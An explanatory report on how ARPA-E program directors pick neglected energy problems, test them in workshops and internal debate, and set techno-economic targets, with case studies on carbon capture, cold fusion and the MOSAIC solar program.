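# How ARPA-E program directors design research programs, and how much the design matters

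## What ARPA-E is and what a program director decides

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is an agency of the US Department of Energy that funds high-risk research on energy technology. Universities, companies, nonprofits and national laboratories do all the research. ARPA-E's director, Conner Prochaska, writes in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance* (2026) that the agency has put $4.2 billion into about 1,700 projects since 2009. Most projects belong to a program conceived by one technical expert, the program director. A program director chooses an energy problem, writes a public call for proposals, recommends which ones to fund and then supervises the teams. People who have studied or worked at the agency disagree about which of these tasks affects the results most.

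### Origin and place in the Department of Energy

The National Academies, the private, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science, proposed such an agency in 2005. Their report on American competitiveness, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, urged Congress to copy DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative technology for the military. The report asked for a very small staff that would turn over every three or four years, with DARPA's freedom in hiring and contracting, in a passage reprinted in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). It also recommended a budget of $300 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years. Congress created the agency in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when it received $15 million in regular funds and $400 million from that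 year's economic stimulus. Its annual budget has since stayed below $500 million.

Similar efforts had gone badly before. From 1977 to 2000, the Department of Energy ran a small office for novel, high-risk energy research under ordinary civil service rules and within the department's usual hierarchy. The National Academies judge that it never achieved "transformational" results. In 2002, the Department of Homeland Security got its own agency modeled on DARPA. The new agency's budget in 2007 was $38 million, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion, and the department mostly limited it to conventional, moderate-risk research.

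ARPA-E has legal protections that neither of these had. The president appoints its director, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the director reports directly to the secretary of energy. The agency can hire up to 120 scientific and professional staff outside the civil service laws. Congress votes on its budget separately from the rest of the department's and does not divide the money among technologies, so a program director with an unusual idea doesn't have to find a budget line that fits it.

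The department's other research offices work differently from ARPA-E. The Office of Science exists to deliver scientific discoveries and major scientific tools, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It had $8.25 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The applied offices each look after a group of energy sources or technologies. The Trump administration recently reorganized them into an Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation and an Office of Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy. Such offices often follow a technology roadmap and support one technology through many stages of development, whereas ARPA-E provides funding for a few years and expects somebody else to take over. ARPA-E can also work across the boundaries between the applied offices, according to *Federal Energy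 RD&D*, a Washington think tank briefing (Cunliff and Nguyen, 2021). Its past programs have dealt with power transistors, dry cooling for power plants and crop roots.

ARPA-E is modeled on DARPA, whose grantees sell largely into a single military procurement system. ARPA-E's grantees must instead find buyers in ordinary energy markets, so its program directors have to think about cost from the beginning, and the agency employs technology-to-market advisers to help each team plan for commercial use.

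Congress gave ARPA-E $350 million for fiscal 2026, which the House Appropriations Committee puts at $110 million below the previous year. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $200 million and the committee recommended $300 million. Prochaska, a former Navy intelligence officer, was still ARPA-E's director in November 2026, when Ruiz (2026) profiled him in *From Hunting Submarines to Hunting Energy Breakthroughs*. The agency had 16 program directors in 2016.

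### Programs and the people who run them

An ARPA-E program is one funding call on one technical problem, together with the projects the agency funds under it, each of which is one team's work. Elsewhere in the Department of Energy, "program" can also mean a standing activity with permanent staff and no end date. MOSAIC, an ARPA-E program on small solar cells with built-in light concentrators, had 11 projects and $24 million in funding. The agency now typically spends between $10 million and nearly $50 million on a program.

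MOSAIC was a focused program, meaning that ARPA-E chose the problem before anyone applied. The agency also issues an open call every three years, named OPEN, for proposals on any energy technology. It issued the latest in 2024 and plans the next for 2027, according to the Department of Energy. By 2015 the open calls accounted for about a third of ARPA-E's funding. In December 2026 the agency announced another route, FASTER. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a test of quicker funding decisions for exploratory research outside the established programs.

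By law, program directors serve three-year terms, which the agency can renew. Most stay three to five years, according to ARPA-E's *Program Director* job posting, which lists a doctorate and at least ten years in research and development as qualifications. The law gives program directors wide latitude to identify research themes, create programs, recommend projects for funding, supervise them and recommend ending those that fail.

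Program directors only recommend, and final approval belongs to the director of the agency. The director must approve a program before the call goes out, decides which applicants to encourage after the first round, and selects the projects that will receive money. Accounts of ARPA-E often simplify this. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, the National Academies' announcement of their second evaluation of the agency, writes that program directors use their own expertise and discretion to choose which projects get funded. That may well be right about who does the thinking, but the agency's director formally makes the selection.

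Hiring a program director is, in effect, the first step in designing a program. The National Academies' 2017 assessment reported that new programs seemed to come almost solely from ideas that candidates had pitched in their job interviews. The current job posting still requires a two-page program concept, though successful candidates need not pursue it. Whom the agency hires therefore affects which problems it takes up. Lowry reports that hiring has shifted toward late-career people and those from national laboratories, and away from people whose experience is only in industry. A large majority of today's program directors have never worked at a startup. The second evaluation recommends that ARPA-E deliberately recruit from a wider range of expertise and career stages.

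### The Heilmeier questions

Candidates must build their two pages around the Heilmeier questions, a checklist for judging a research idea that takes its name from George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA. In ARPA-E's version, slightly condensed, a candidate has to answer the following:

- What is the problem, why is it hard, and what is the aim, in words free of jargon?
- How do people deal with it today, and where does current practice run out?
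- What is new in this approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What is the impact, and how will anyone measure it?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final "exams"?

Most of these questions would suit any grant application. The one about impact is more demanding than it looks, because ARPA-E tells candidates to name the most relevant techno-economic metrics, which combine technical performance and cost, and to compare them with the current state of the art. "Better solar panels" would be too vague an answer. In one category of the MOSAIC call, ARPA-E asked for systems that harvested more than 30 percent of the incoming solar energy and cost less than $125 per square meter to produce. A reader can compare figures like these with those for existing panels.

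The "exams" are tests that the candidate specifies before any work begins, one for the middle of the program and one for the end, so that a person with no stake in the idea could tell whether it was working. Without a mid-term exam, a program director three years into a failing program could always say that success was a little further off.

Candidates who get the job face the same demands again. Cunliff and Nguyen write that, to qualify for funding, each program needs an explanation of how its success would change the global energy landscape, a list of the main barriers, and milestones and metrics for judging progress. Prochaska's shorter version is "if it works, will it matter?" He repeated it in an interview about Unlock, a new program on recovering more oil, gas, geothermal heat and critical minerals from underground. In the interview, KRWG's *U.S. Department of Energy announces new federal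 funding to increase oil* (2026), he also said that the agency puts metrics on its programs but does not try to prescribe a specific idea. In a focused program, the agency is usually meant to define the problem and the measure of success and leave the technical solution to the applicants.

### From program idea to project

The table follows the sequence the National Academies described in 2017. The last column marks where a program director can affect the result.

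| Step | What happens | Who decides | Point of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program idea | The program director looks for a problem that other funders neglect, tests it in a workshop and defends it before the other program directors | The agency's director approves or refuses the program | Program design |
| Call | ARPA-E publishes a funding announcement with the problem, technical categories and performance targets | The program director leads the team that writes it | Program design |
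| Concept paper | Applicants send five to seven pages, and outside experts score them | A review board recommends; the agency's director decides whom to encourage | Project choice |
| Full application | Encouraged applicants send a complete proposal, outside experts review it and applicants may reply to the reviews | The board recommends; the agency's director selects | Project choice |
| Award | Agency and team negotiate the budget, intellectual property and milestones over about 90 days | The program director negotiates the technical milestones | Between project choice and active management |
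| Project | The team works, typically for up to three years, and reports every quarter | The program director can revise milestones or recommend ending the work | Active management |

The program director usually chairs the review board. The board takes account of the experts' scores, but they do not bind it.

In its first call, in May 2009, ARPA-E received 3,700 concept papers, encouraged 334 full applications and selected 37 projects, or one for every hundred concept papers. Concept papers spare most applicants the work of writing a full proposal that has little chance of being funded. They also give the program director an early view of what the field can offer. Those who go on to submit a full application must explain why other funders will not support the work.

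Most awards are cooperative agreements, a type of federal funding distinct from grants and contracts, in which the funder expects to be substantially involved in the work. Recipients of an ordinary research grant are left largely alone until the final report. Under ARPA-E's agreements, the agency may intervene at any time, redirect the technical work and stop a project that misses its milestones. Program directors and their staff review quarterly reports, visit sites and hold regular calls, which can become weekly when a team is in trouble. By May 2015, ARPA-E had ended 21 of the roughly 400 projects it had funded early because they missed milestones. The agency sets aside all of a project's money at the start, so a team that meets its milestones does not depend on the next year's appropriation.

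### Three places to look for the cause of a good result

Program design covers everything the agency settles before proposals arrive: the problem, the targets, the technical categories, the budget and the efforts to attract particular kinds of applicants. Project choice is deciding which proposals to fund. Active management is what the program director does with the projects after they are funded.

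Suppose a battery program produces one product that sells. The program director may have seen that nobody was paying for that kind of battery and set a cost target that attracted chemists from another field, in which case the program design succeeded. Or several funders may have been considering the same problem, and ARPA-E's program director picked a proposal that the outside reviewers disliked, in which case project choice deserves the credit. Or the winning team may have started with a poor electrode and changed it in the second year after a hard conversation during a site visit. An outsider could not tell which of these happened.

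These activities also overlap. In 2012 program directors told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they sometimes negotiated an applicant's budget, scope and milestones while still selecting projects. They also said that they might fund several approaches with different levels of risk to raise the odds that at least one would work, which is a decision about the whole program made while choosing projects.

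What a funder should copy to get ARPA-E's results depends on whether program design, project choice or active management matters most. If program design matters most, the funder needs people who can find a neglected problem and state it well, and must give them time to do so before awarding any money. If project choice and active management matter more, it needs good judges of proposals and staff with the authority to intervene, and the exact wording of the call is secondary. A more skeptical view is that the agency should let applicants define the problem, because they may know of opportunities that no program director has noticed. ARPA-E's open calls are the closest it has come to testing this view, although the National Academies found that ARPA-E sorted even these proposals into technical categories with performance targets.

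## From an idea to an approved program

Before ARPA-E funds an idea pitched in a job interview, the program director has to show that nobody else is paying for the work and that researchers could plausibly reach the targets. According to the National Academies, the process begins with a broad survey of the field.

According to the National Academies, program directors spend their first 12 to 18 months designing programs and soliciting projects, while also running projects inherited from departed colleagues. A director on a three-year term who learns in the tenth month that the original idea was poor has little time to develop another.

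### The deep dive

ARPA-E calls the survey a "deep dive." The program director and technical staff start with a broad theme and look for narrower topics within it. They read the scientific literature, visit universities and companies, commission outside studies and go to conferences. By the end they should know the state of the art, the leading research groups and the main technical obstacles. One of the agency's first program directors spent six months asking people in the energy field about gaps in research on power grids.

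ARPA-E can also publish technical questions in a request for information, a public notice that offers no money. The answers help the agency decide whether to issue a call on the topic, and they can come from people the program director would never have thought to visit.

The idea comes before the search, and a program director who was hired partly for an idea has a reason to find it promising and neglected. The agency's priorities narrow the search further. Ilan Gur, a former program director, told the National Academies that the first program directors could explore freely because no programs existed yet. ARPA-E later hired people partly for their expertise in broad areas it had already identified as strategic. A deep dive therefore often tests an idea the program director already has, and it works only if the director is willing to give that idea up.

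### White space and how to test for it

The program director looks for what ARPA-E calls white space, meaning a technical problem or a stage in a technology's development that no other public or private organization is funding. The National Academies distinguish two kinds of white space.

One kind is a gap in the funding pipeline. Federal agencies often rate how mature a technology is on a nine-point scale of "technology readiness levels," from a basic scientific principle at level 1 to a proven working system at level 9. Suppose a science office pays for research on a new filter up to level 2, and companies become interested once a prototype exists at level 5. The filter may stall at level 3 even though everyone agrees it is a good idea. ARPA-E can pay for the missing stage. In its early calls, ARPA-E required applicants to rate their own technologies, and most of the projects it funded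 started at levels 2 to 4.

The other kind is a capability that ARPA-E judges strategically important but that is just beyond what is now technically possible. It may be that no funder believes such a capability can be achieved, so there is no pipeline to repair.

A problem can be neglected without being big. The National Academies contrast programs such as BEEST, which sought dramatically better batteries for electric cars, with programs such as GRID DATA, which paid for realistic models and datasets of the electricity system that anyone could use. Better car batteries could change an industry, while open grid data meets a need that other funders had overlooked and may help somebody else make the larger advance. The National Academies consider both kinds of program worthwhile, but a program director who has shown that a problem is neglected still has to answer the Heilmeier question of who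 would care about a solution.

Program directors check whether a research area is neglected by talking to research managers elsewhere in the Department of Energy. They ask what those managers' offices are working on, share draft ideas and ask whether anyone is already doing the research. One program director told the National Academies that "you know you're on the right track" if colleagues give blank stares or reply that the idea will never work.

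A blank stare suggests that the colleague has never come across such work, which is decent evidence that nobody is funding it. A colleague who replies that the idea will never work has considered and rejected it, so the department is unlikely to fund it. But the colleague may also be right, since bad ideas get this reply at least as often as good ones, and probably more often.

These conversations are mostly informal, and their quality varies by office. The department's electricity office sent staff to ARPA-E workshops and had them help evaluate proposals, to avoid funding the same work. Even so, its representative said both sides would do better to consult each other before issuing their calls for proposals. Each team must explain in its full application why other funders won't support its project, but this check comes too late to change the program's design.

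### Carbon capture: finding a gap in a crowded field

In 2010 ARPA-E launched IMPACCT, a program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plant exhaust, with 15 projects and $41 million in funding. The Department of Energy was already a large funder of carbon capture and had worked on it for decades, so ARPA-E could not claim that the whole subject was neglected. It had to find the white space within the field.

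The department's 2007 roadmap described many laboratory and pilot projects for capturing carbon dioxide from coal-fired plants. They took four approaches: liquids that absorb carbon dioxide, solids that trap it, membranes that filter it out, and burning fuel in oxygen instead of air, which leaves a purer stream of carbon dioxide. The roadmap had nothing comparable for plants that burn natural gas.

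ARPA-E opened its program to both coal- and gas-fired plants. It funded new kinds of membranes and solid materials, along with spongelike materials, biological enzymes and cryogenic methods, which separate carbon dioxide by cooling it. According to the National Academies, the department was not considering these approaches. Anyone could have seen from the roadmap that gas-fired plants were a gap. The claim about membranes and solids was harder to check because the department was already funding both, and only a specialist could say whether ARPA-E's versions were different enough to count as neglected.

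After reviewing the results, the department's Office of Fossil Energy took up 3 of the 15 projects. The National Academies count this as evidence that ARPA-E connects early laboratory work with the offices that develop technologies further. That seems fair, since the specialists who ran the older research effort found some of the new work worth continuing, but the evidence is modest. The office might have reached the same ideas a few years later without ARPA-E. One project in five is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the department's own laboratory projects go on to the next stage.

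The fossil energy office's representative told the National Academies that coordination with ARPA-E was "poor and partial." The two had held face-to-face discussions, and both were interested in carbon capture, but they had organized no joint workshops, joint calls or shared roadmaps. Asked whether the rest of the department should adopt any of ARPA-E's practices, the representative said no. The fossil energy office was the best placed to tell a program director what carbon capture work was already under way, and the most likely to pay for successful projects afterward. A program can evidently find white space without close cooperation, but it has to rely more on published plans and its own specialists.

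### What happens at a workshop

Once the program director has a candidate problem, ARPA-E invites leading people from the relevant sciences, engineering and business to a technical workshop, partly so that specialists who rarely meet can hear one another. The program director wants to learn from them what the best current technology can do, how researchers might get past the main obstacles, and which performance targets the technical community considers "aggressive yet reachable."

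Program directors arrive at such targets through argument. Industry would probably reach a target without ARPA-E if everyone in the room could already meet it. But if nobody believes it can be met, serious teams will stay away, and the agency will hear mainly from people willing to promise anything. Suppose a program director proposes a battery at half of today's cost. A chemist objects that the cheaper electrode wears out after a few hundred charges. A manufacturer replies that buyers of backup power could accept that because they seldom use their batteries. The program director might then keep the cost target, relax the lifetime target and aim the program at backup power.

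In October 2021 ARPA-E held a two-day workshop on low-energy nuclear reactions, better known as cold fusion. The field's central claim, which is much disputed, is that atomic nuclei can fuse inside metals at ordinary temperatures. ISCMNS's *ARPA-E Low-Energy Nuclear Reactions Workshop Materials*, a page from a society of researchers in the field, reprints the agency's statement of purpose. ARPA-E wanted help developing metrics for a possible program. It asked participants to focus on how to get at least one experiment that worked on demand and produced evidence that would convince scientists outside the field.

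The speakers came from inside and outside the agency. Greco (2021), an ARPA-E fellow, reviewed the Department of Energy's two earlier evaluations of cold fusion in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, so the participants heard the official doubts as well as the new proposals. Forsley (2021) presented work from within the field in *Condensed Matter Nuclear Reactions in Nano-Materials*. He was the chief technology officer of a company and the deputy head of a NASA project on fusion inside metals.

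Some workshops lead to no funding, but the National Academies report that these still influence the direction of ARPA-E's projects in the same area. For instance, a program director may learn that the obstacle is not where they expected. Knowing how many workshops end without funding would help show whether workshops affect the decision to start a program or are a formality.

ARPA-E also uses workshops to recruit program directors. Members of the National Academies committee who attended one heard the agency's deputy director for technology ask the audience for candidates. Some people who comment on one program may therefore later design another.

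DARPA plans programs more ambitiously. It has long held "summer studies," in which its program managers and leading scientists and engineers review military problems and future research areas together, then set up task forces on possible new programs. Afterward, its managers give seed money to researchers working on related themes who may not know one another, and try to form them into a community. The National Academies found that ARPA-E held no such intensive gatherings of a whole research community to decide which problems to solve. They described ARPA-E's efforts to build new communities as ad hoc, with only anecdotal evidence of success.

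They attribute much of the difference to money. DARPA's budget was about ten times as large and did not face the threat of being cut to zero each year, so the agency could follow one strategic problem for decades. An ARPA-E workshop has the narrower purpose of testing a problem that a program director has already chosen. It is less suited to asking an entire field what the agency should work on.

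### Whether the guests bias the design

The people who know most about a neglected problem often hope to be paid to solve it. If they help set the targets, they can push for numbers their own technology will meet, or for a definition of the problem that excludes their competitors. They may also argue for easy targets. The National Academies report that when ARPA-E negotiates milestones with teams it has funded, the teams tend to propose ones they believe they can achieve, and the agency presses them to go further. There is no obvious reason to expect the same people to be bolder at a workshop.

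The process has some protections. Guests who work on competing technologies can correct one another, and people from industry have less reason to defend a favorite laboratory method. Anyone can respond to a request for information. Program directors also leave after a few years, so they have less time to build a circle of regular grantees. By contrast, the electricity office's managers had typically held their jobs for a very long time and had developed constituencies, which the National Academies say inhibited robust debate there.

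The National Academies concluded that ARPA-E had so far kept its independence from groups seeking funding. They based this on broader findings about how the agency develops programs and selects projects, and about its influence on the rest of the department. A more direct test would compare workshop guest lists with the lists of winners. But overlap would be hard to interpret in a small field, where an honest program director would invite the best researchers and then fund many of them. The clearest sign of bias would be a target that only one guest's technology could meet. The best chance to catch this is in the next step, when people with no stake in the field examine the proposal.

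### Constructive confrontation and the director's decision

After the workshop, the program director may propose a program to the other program directors, who try to find its weaknesses. ARPA-E calls this "constructive confrontation," a phrase it took from Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel. Nearly everyone the National Academies consulted mentioned it.

The practice works only if people can criticize the technical merits of an idea without fear of reprisal, and the person who proposed it trusts that the critics want to improve it. ARPA-E tries to build that trust by requiring all its program directors to be in the office together during a "Program Director Week" twice a month. Several former program directors said the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

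In an internal debate, critics from outside the field can ask questions that its specialists have stopped asking. Someone who works on crop roots may wonder why a grid program assumes that utilities will buy the device, or why the target is 30 percent and not 20. That person is less likely to notice that a particular transistor design failed for reasons only a handful of engineers know. Workshops and internal debates therefore catch different mistakes. Workshop guests know the field in more detail but, unlike the critics in the debate, have interests to protect.

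The program director then revises the proposal and takes it to the agency's director, who is expected to engage with its technical content and can reject the proposal. The National Academies described this sequence in 2017. An August 2025 executive order introduced political review of grant announcements across the federal government, so their account may no longer cover every step between the agency director's approval and the announcement's publication.

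The time from workshop to funding call varies widely. ARPA-E held a workshop for its fusion program BETHE in mid-August 2019 and published the funding announcement about twelve weeks later, on November 7 (Hsu, Handley and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts*). After the cold fusion workshop, the agency took almost eleven months to announce a call, which was for a small set of exploratory projects instead of a full program.

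### Testing an idea with small awards

ARPA-E can fund work on an idea without creating a full program. In 2017 the National Academies described two sizes of project. Technology development projects typically ran for three years and cost $2 million to $10 million each, and were meant to produce a laboratory prototype. Proof-of-concept projects lasted 6 to 18 months, cost less than $1 million, and were meant to provide the first data for or against a new idea.

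The agency can also fund a group of small projects on one question, which it calls an exploratory topic. These topics are meant to inform new programs, and the cold fusion topic belonged to a solicitation named "Topics Informing New Program Areas." A program director who suspects that a problem deserves $30 million can first spend a few million testing the weakest point in the argument. If the result is bad, the agency has lost less money and has not recruited a dozen teams to a problem it may soon abandon.

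Sometimes the weakest point is measurement rather than the technology itself. In 2019 ARPA-E put about $8 million into eight projects on transportable instruments for fusion experiments. Small fusion companies often cannot afford to build every instrument they need, and without good measurements neither they nor the agency can tell whether a machine is working. Shared instruments make it easier to judge later, larger projects.

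A drawback of small awards is that a failed experiment may be hard to interpret. If a team spends a year looking for an effect and finds nothing, the effect may not exist, or the team may not have created the right conditions for it. The agency then has to decide whether to pay for another attempt. Cold fusion research had been stuck at this point for three decades.

### Cold fusion and the case for leaving a field alone

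One objection to searching for white space is that a field may be neglected because competent people looked at it and found nothing. This objection is especially strong for cold fusion, a field ARPA-E picked.

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion on a tabletop. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than they could otherwise explain and attributed it to deuterium nuclei fusing inside the palladium. The claim was attractive because a single nuclear reaction releases 1 to 10 million electronvolts, compared with about one electronvolt for a chemical reaction, according to Greco's slides.

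Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed. A Department of Energy panel reported largely against the claims in November 1989, and the field lost its funding and reputation, as *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) recounts. Messinger, Metzler and Price are not neutral, since some of them work in the field and Metzler spoke at ARPA-E's workshop, but their history includes evidence on both sides. In a second review in 2004, a third of the department's 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions, and the panel agreed almost unanimously that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Google later paid for about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers. The researchers reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion but might not have reached the conditions it was supposed to need.

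Cold fusion was white space by ARPA-E's usual tests. Many physicists would have said that it would never work, and ARPA-E itself had declared it ineligible for BETHE, its 2019 fusion program. But a perpetual motion machine would pass these tests just as easily, so reopening the subject needs further justification.

Messinger and colleagues offer one justification, which they call "Big Bang, Low Bar." The more the world would lose by wrongly dismissing an idea, the less evidence the idea should need to stay under consideration. Suppose a working form of cold fusion would be worth $100 billion and a fair test costs $10 million. The test then pays for itself, on average, if the chance of success is better than 1 in 10,000. This is a reasonable way to think about a small test, but it provides no way to estimate the probability, and anyone can raise an idea's claimed value by promising more. An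 agency that used the argument without an independent check on the odds would fund whoever made the largest claims.

The National Academies list revisiting a failed approach in light of related advances or changed economic conditions as one sign that a program might be transformational. A program director who wants to return to an abandoned field should therefore be able to name what has changed. For cold fusion, ARPA-E pointed to recent progress in the research and to a stalemate in which researchers needed convincing evidence to get funding but could not produce it without funding.

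The agency planned to break the stalemate in two phases. It would first pay for work toward one repeatable experiment that outside scientists would accept. It would support broader research on the phenomenon and its possible use for energy only if that work succeeded. The agency began gathering interested researchers in July 2022 with its *Announcement of Teaming Partner List for an upcoming Exploratory Topic* (2022). It announced up to $10 million on September 13, according to Nuclear News' *No cold feet* (2022). In the announcement, which Nucleation Capital (2022) reposted, then acting director Jenny Gerbi said she wanted a conclusive answer to whether the field should "move forward, or does it not show promise."

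ARPA-E made two choices in designing the call because of the field's history. It asked teams to test specific hypotheses, not simply repeat old experiments. The original descriptions had often left out details that might matter, such as how the researchers had prepared the metal, so a failed repetition settled little. It also prioritized detecting radiation over measuring heat. Small errors in measuring heat can look like a discovery, and extra heat does not by itself prove that a nuclear reaction has happened. Neutrons and other particles with millions of electronvolts of energy are much harder to explain by chemistry. Most of cold fusion researchers' evidence concerned heat, so ARPA-E was asking them for a kind of evidence they had produced less often. That counts against the suspicion that its workshop guests had simply written the call to suit themselves.

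The agency selected eight projects in February 2023 (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $2 million to fire lasers at metals loaded with hydrogen and look for neutrons, according to ARPA-E's project descriptions (2025). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received $1.5 million to look for reactions at very low energies. The agency also funded specialist teams at the University of Michigan and Texas Tech University to measure radiation and analyze materials.

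### What the Berkeley experiment found

In December 2025 the Berkeley group and its partners at the University of California, Davis, released a preprint, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025), which reports fusion rates far above what standard theory predicts. Their experiment differed from the one in Utah. They used a thin foil of palladium or titanium as a wall between two chambers. On one side, an electric current drove deuterium from heavy water into the metal. On the other, they fired a beam of deuterium ions at the foil and counted the protons and neutrons that fusion produces.

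Deuterium nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge. They can still fuse through quantum tunneling, but the probability falls exponentially as the collision energy drops. Electrons in a metal partly hide the charges from each other. Physicists represent this "screening" as a small bonus to the energy of the collision:

E_eff = E + U_e

Here E is the actual collision energy and U_e is the screening energy of the material. In palladium, the team estimated U_e at 0.8 thousand electronvolts (keV) with the beam alone and 1.7 keV when they also loaded the foil with deuterium using an electric current. The corresponding estimates for titanium were 0.3 and 0.9 keV. Each estimate had an uncertainty of 0.2 keV.

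These estimates fit the data for collisions between 2.5 and 6.5 keV. Below that, the fusion yield leveled off instead of continuing to fall steeply as predicted, and it stayed level down to 0.25 keV, the lowest energy the team tried. At that energy, fusion was more than 10^18 times as frequent as theory predicts for bare nuclei, a ratio that is so large mostly because the predicted rate is almost zero. Karahadian and colleagues put the amount of fusion many orders of magnitude below what energy production would require.

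When the team loaded the foils with deuterium but switched the beam off, the proton signal dropped to the background level. This is the most important result for the old controversy, because Fleischmann and Pons had claimed that loading alone was enough to cause fusion. In this experiment, fusion happened only when an accelerator fired ions into the metal. Physicists already knew that this can produce fusion and that electrons in the metal can raise the rate. The new finding is how large the effect seems to become at very low energies. The team suggests that defects in the metal or an unknown nuclear resonance might explain it, but has not settled on a cause.

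It is too soon to call the preprint an early sign that ARPA-E's effort has succeeded, as Messinger and colleagues do. The agency's standard was a repeatable experiment that convinces the wider scientific community, so other laboratories would first have to find the same leveling-off with their own equipment. If they do, ARPA-E will have helped uncover an interesting physics problem for a fairly small sum. That would be a good reason for the Office of Science to study nuclear reactions in metals, but not yet much of a reason for ARPA-E to start a full program on cold fusion as an energy source.

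## How numerical targets are set and written into the call

ARPA-E program directors usually start by estimating how cheap a new technology would have to be to displace the one customers buy today. They then work backward from that price to quantities that a laboratory can measure, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or the rate at which steel corrodes. Workshop guests help them judge which of these numbers are achievable.

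The method is techno-economic analysis, which means calculating what a technology would cost if researchers achieved a given technical performance. In energy the answer is often a levelized cost, the average price per unit of energy that would cover everything spent on a system over its life, including a return for investors:

levelized cost = lifetime costs ÷ lifetime energy output

Analysts discount both spending and output, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour counts for less the later it comes. Cost targets, such as dollars per square meter, limit the spending. Performance targets, such as efficiency, raise the output, and durability targets make it last long enough to repay the investment.

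A program director can set a levelized cost low enough to beat the incumbent and then solve for whichever quantity is unknown. *A New Model to Determine Installed System Cost and LCOE* (Fu, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a solar team that has estimated its panel's energy yield, upkeep and rate of wear, and can then calculate which combinations of efficiency and panel price would reach a given cost of electricity.

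### MOSAIC: from the price of solar power to a square meter of panel

When ARPA-E designed MOSAIC in 2014, ordinary flat panels converted 16 to 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. They cost roughly $100 per square meter to produce, according to ARPA-E's *MOSAIC Program Overview* (2015). Manufacturers kept improving them, but a standard silicon cell can't in theory convert more than about 29 percent.

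Concentrator panels get around this limit by focusing sunlight on small cells made of several layers of costlier semiconductors. These cells convert around 40 percent of the light but can cost $60,000 per square meter. Each square meter of panel needs only $60 worth of cell if the lenses concentrate sunlight 1,000 times, or $600 worth at 100 times. The concentrators then on sale were bulky and needed machinery to keep them pointed at the sun. They made economic sense mainly in the Southwest, where clouds and air scatter less of the light. MOSAIC teams were to shrink the lenses and cells to fit inside something like an ordinary panel.

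ARPA-E set the same three technical targets for every complete system: at least 30 percent efficiency, a height under 2.5 centimeters and a loss of output below 1 percent a year. The cost target depended on the local sunlight and on how the panel followed the sun. The last two columns of the table show each cost target in dollars per watt, assuming 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, and the price at which a 20-percent-efficient panel would match it.

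| Sunlight | How the panel follows the sun | Cost target per m² | Cost per watt | Matching price of a 20% panel per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct | Conventional tracker tilts the whole panel | $125 | $0.42 | $83 |
| Mostly direct | Mechanism inside a fixed panel | $150 | $0.50 | $100 |
| More scattered | Conventional tracker | $150 | $0.50 | $100 |
| More scattered | Mechanism inside a fixed panel | $175 | $0.58 | $117 |

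In the first row, a square meter of panel at 30 percent efficiency produces 300 watts, so at $125 it costs about $0.42 per watt. A 20 percent efficient panel of the same size produces only 200 watts, so it could cost no more than about $83 to match that.

An ordinary panel at $100 per square meter and 20 percent efficiency already cost $0.50 per watt, so the MOSAIC target for a fixed panel in a sunny region was no cheaper per watt. The savings had to come from the rest of the system. In 2013, mounting, wiring, labor and other non-panel items made up about 80 percent of the cost of an installed system, and much of this cost grows with the area covered.

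In its rooftop illustration, ARPA-E assumed a 20 percent efficient panel at $0.50 per watt and $1.50 per watt for everything else, or $2.00 in total. If half of that $1.50 depends on area, that half comes to $150 per square meter. A 30 percent panel at the same price per watt spreads the $150 over 300 watts instead of 200, so this part of the cost falls from $0.75 to $0.50 per watt and the whole system costs $1.75 per watt. To match that, a 20 percent panel would have to cost half as much, or $50 per square meter. This is why ARPA-E wanted higher efficiency even if the panel itself was no cheaper per watt.

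ARPA-E hoped for complete solar systems at $0.75 per watt for utilities and $1.25 for homes, compared with goals of $1.00 and $1.50 in the Department of Energy's existing solar effort. ARPA-E based its estimate on the new panels costing about as much as ordinary ones, then roughly $100 per square meter, but its own targets allowed $125 to $175. At $150, the extra $50 adds about $0.17 per watt, so a team could meet the rooftop cost target and still miss the system cost that justified the program.

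The efficiency target was also harder than it looks, because ARPA-E counted all the light that reaches a panel over a year, including scattered light that lenses can't focus. A simplified version of its formula is:

efficiency = direct share × efficiency on direct light + scattered share × efficiency on scattered light

ARPA-E told applicants to assume that 25 percent of the light in sunny regions was scattered. A panel that used only direct light would have to convert 40 percent of it to reach 30 percent overall. The expensive cells converted about 40 percent before any losses in the lenses. For cloudier regions, the assumed scattered share was 40 percent, so the same panel would reach only 24 percent overall. To add the missing 6 points, a second set of cheaper cells would have to convert 15 percent of the scattered light.

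ARPA-E took the other two targets from flat panels, the incumbent technology. Flat panels were about 2.5 centimeters thick, and the best lost 1 percent of their output a year or less. A panel that loses 1 percent a year still produces about three-quarters of its original output after 30 years.

### DAYS: one price for storage of any length

DAYS, a 2018 program on long-duration electricity storage, sought systems that could run at full power for 10 to about 100 hours. ARPA-E's *Duration Addition to electricitY Storage (DAYS) Overview* gives the main target as a levelized cost of storage of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour per cycle, whether the system runs for 10 hours or 100. This cost is the amount that storing a kilowatt-hour adds to its price.

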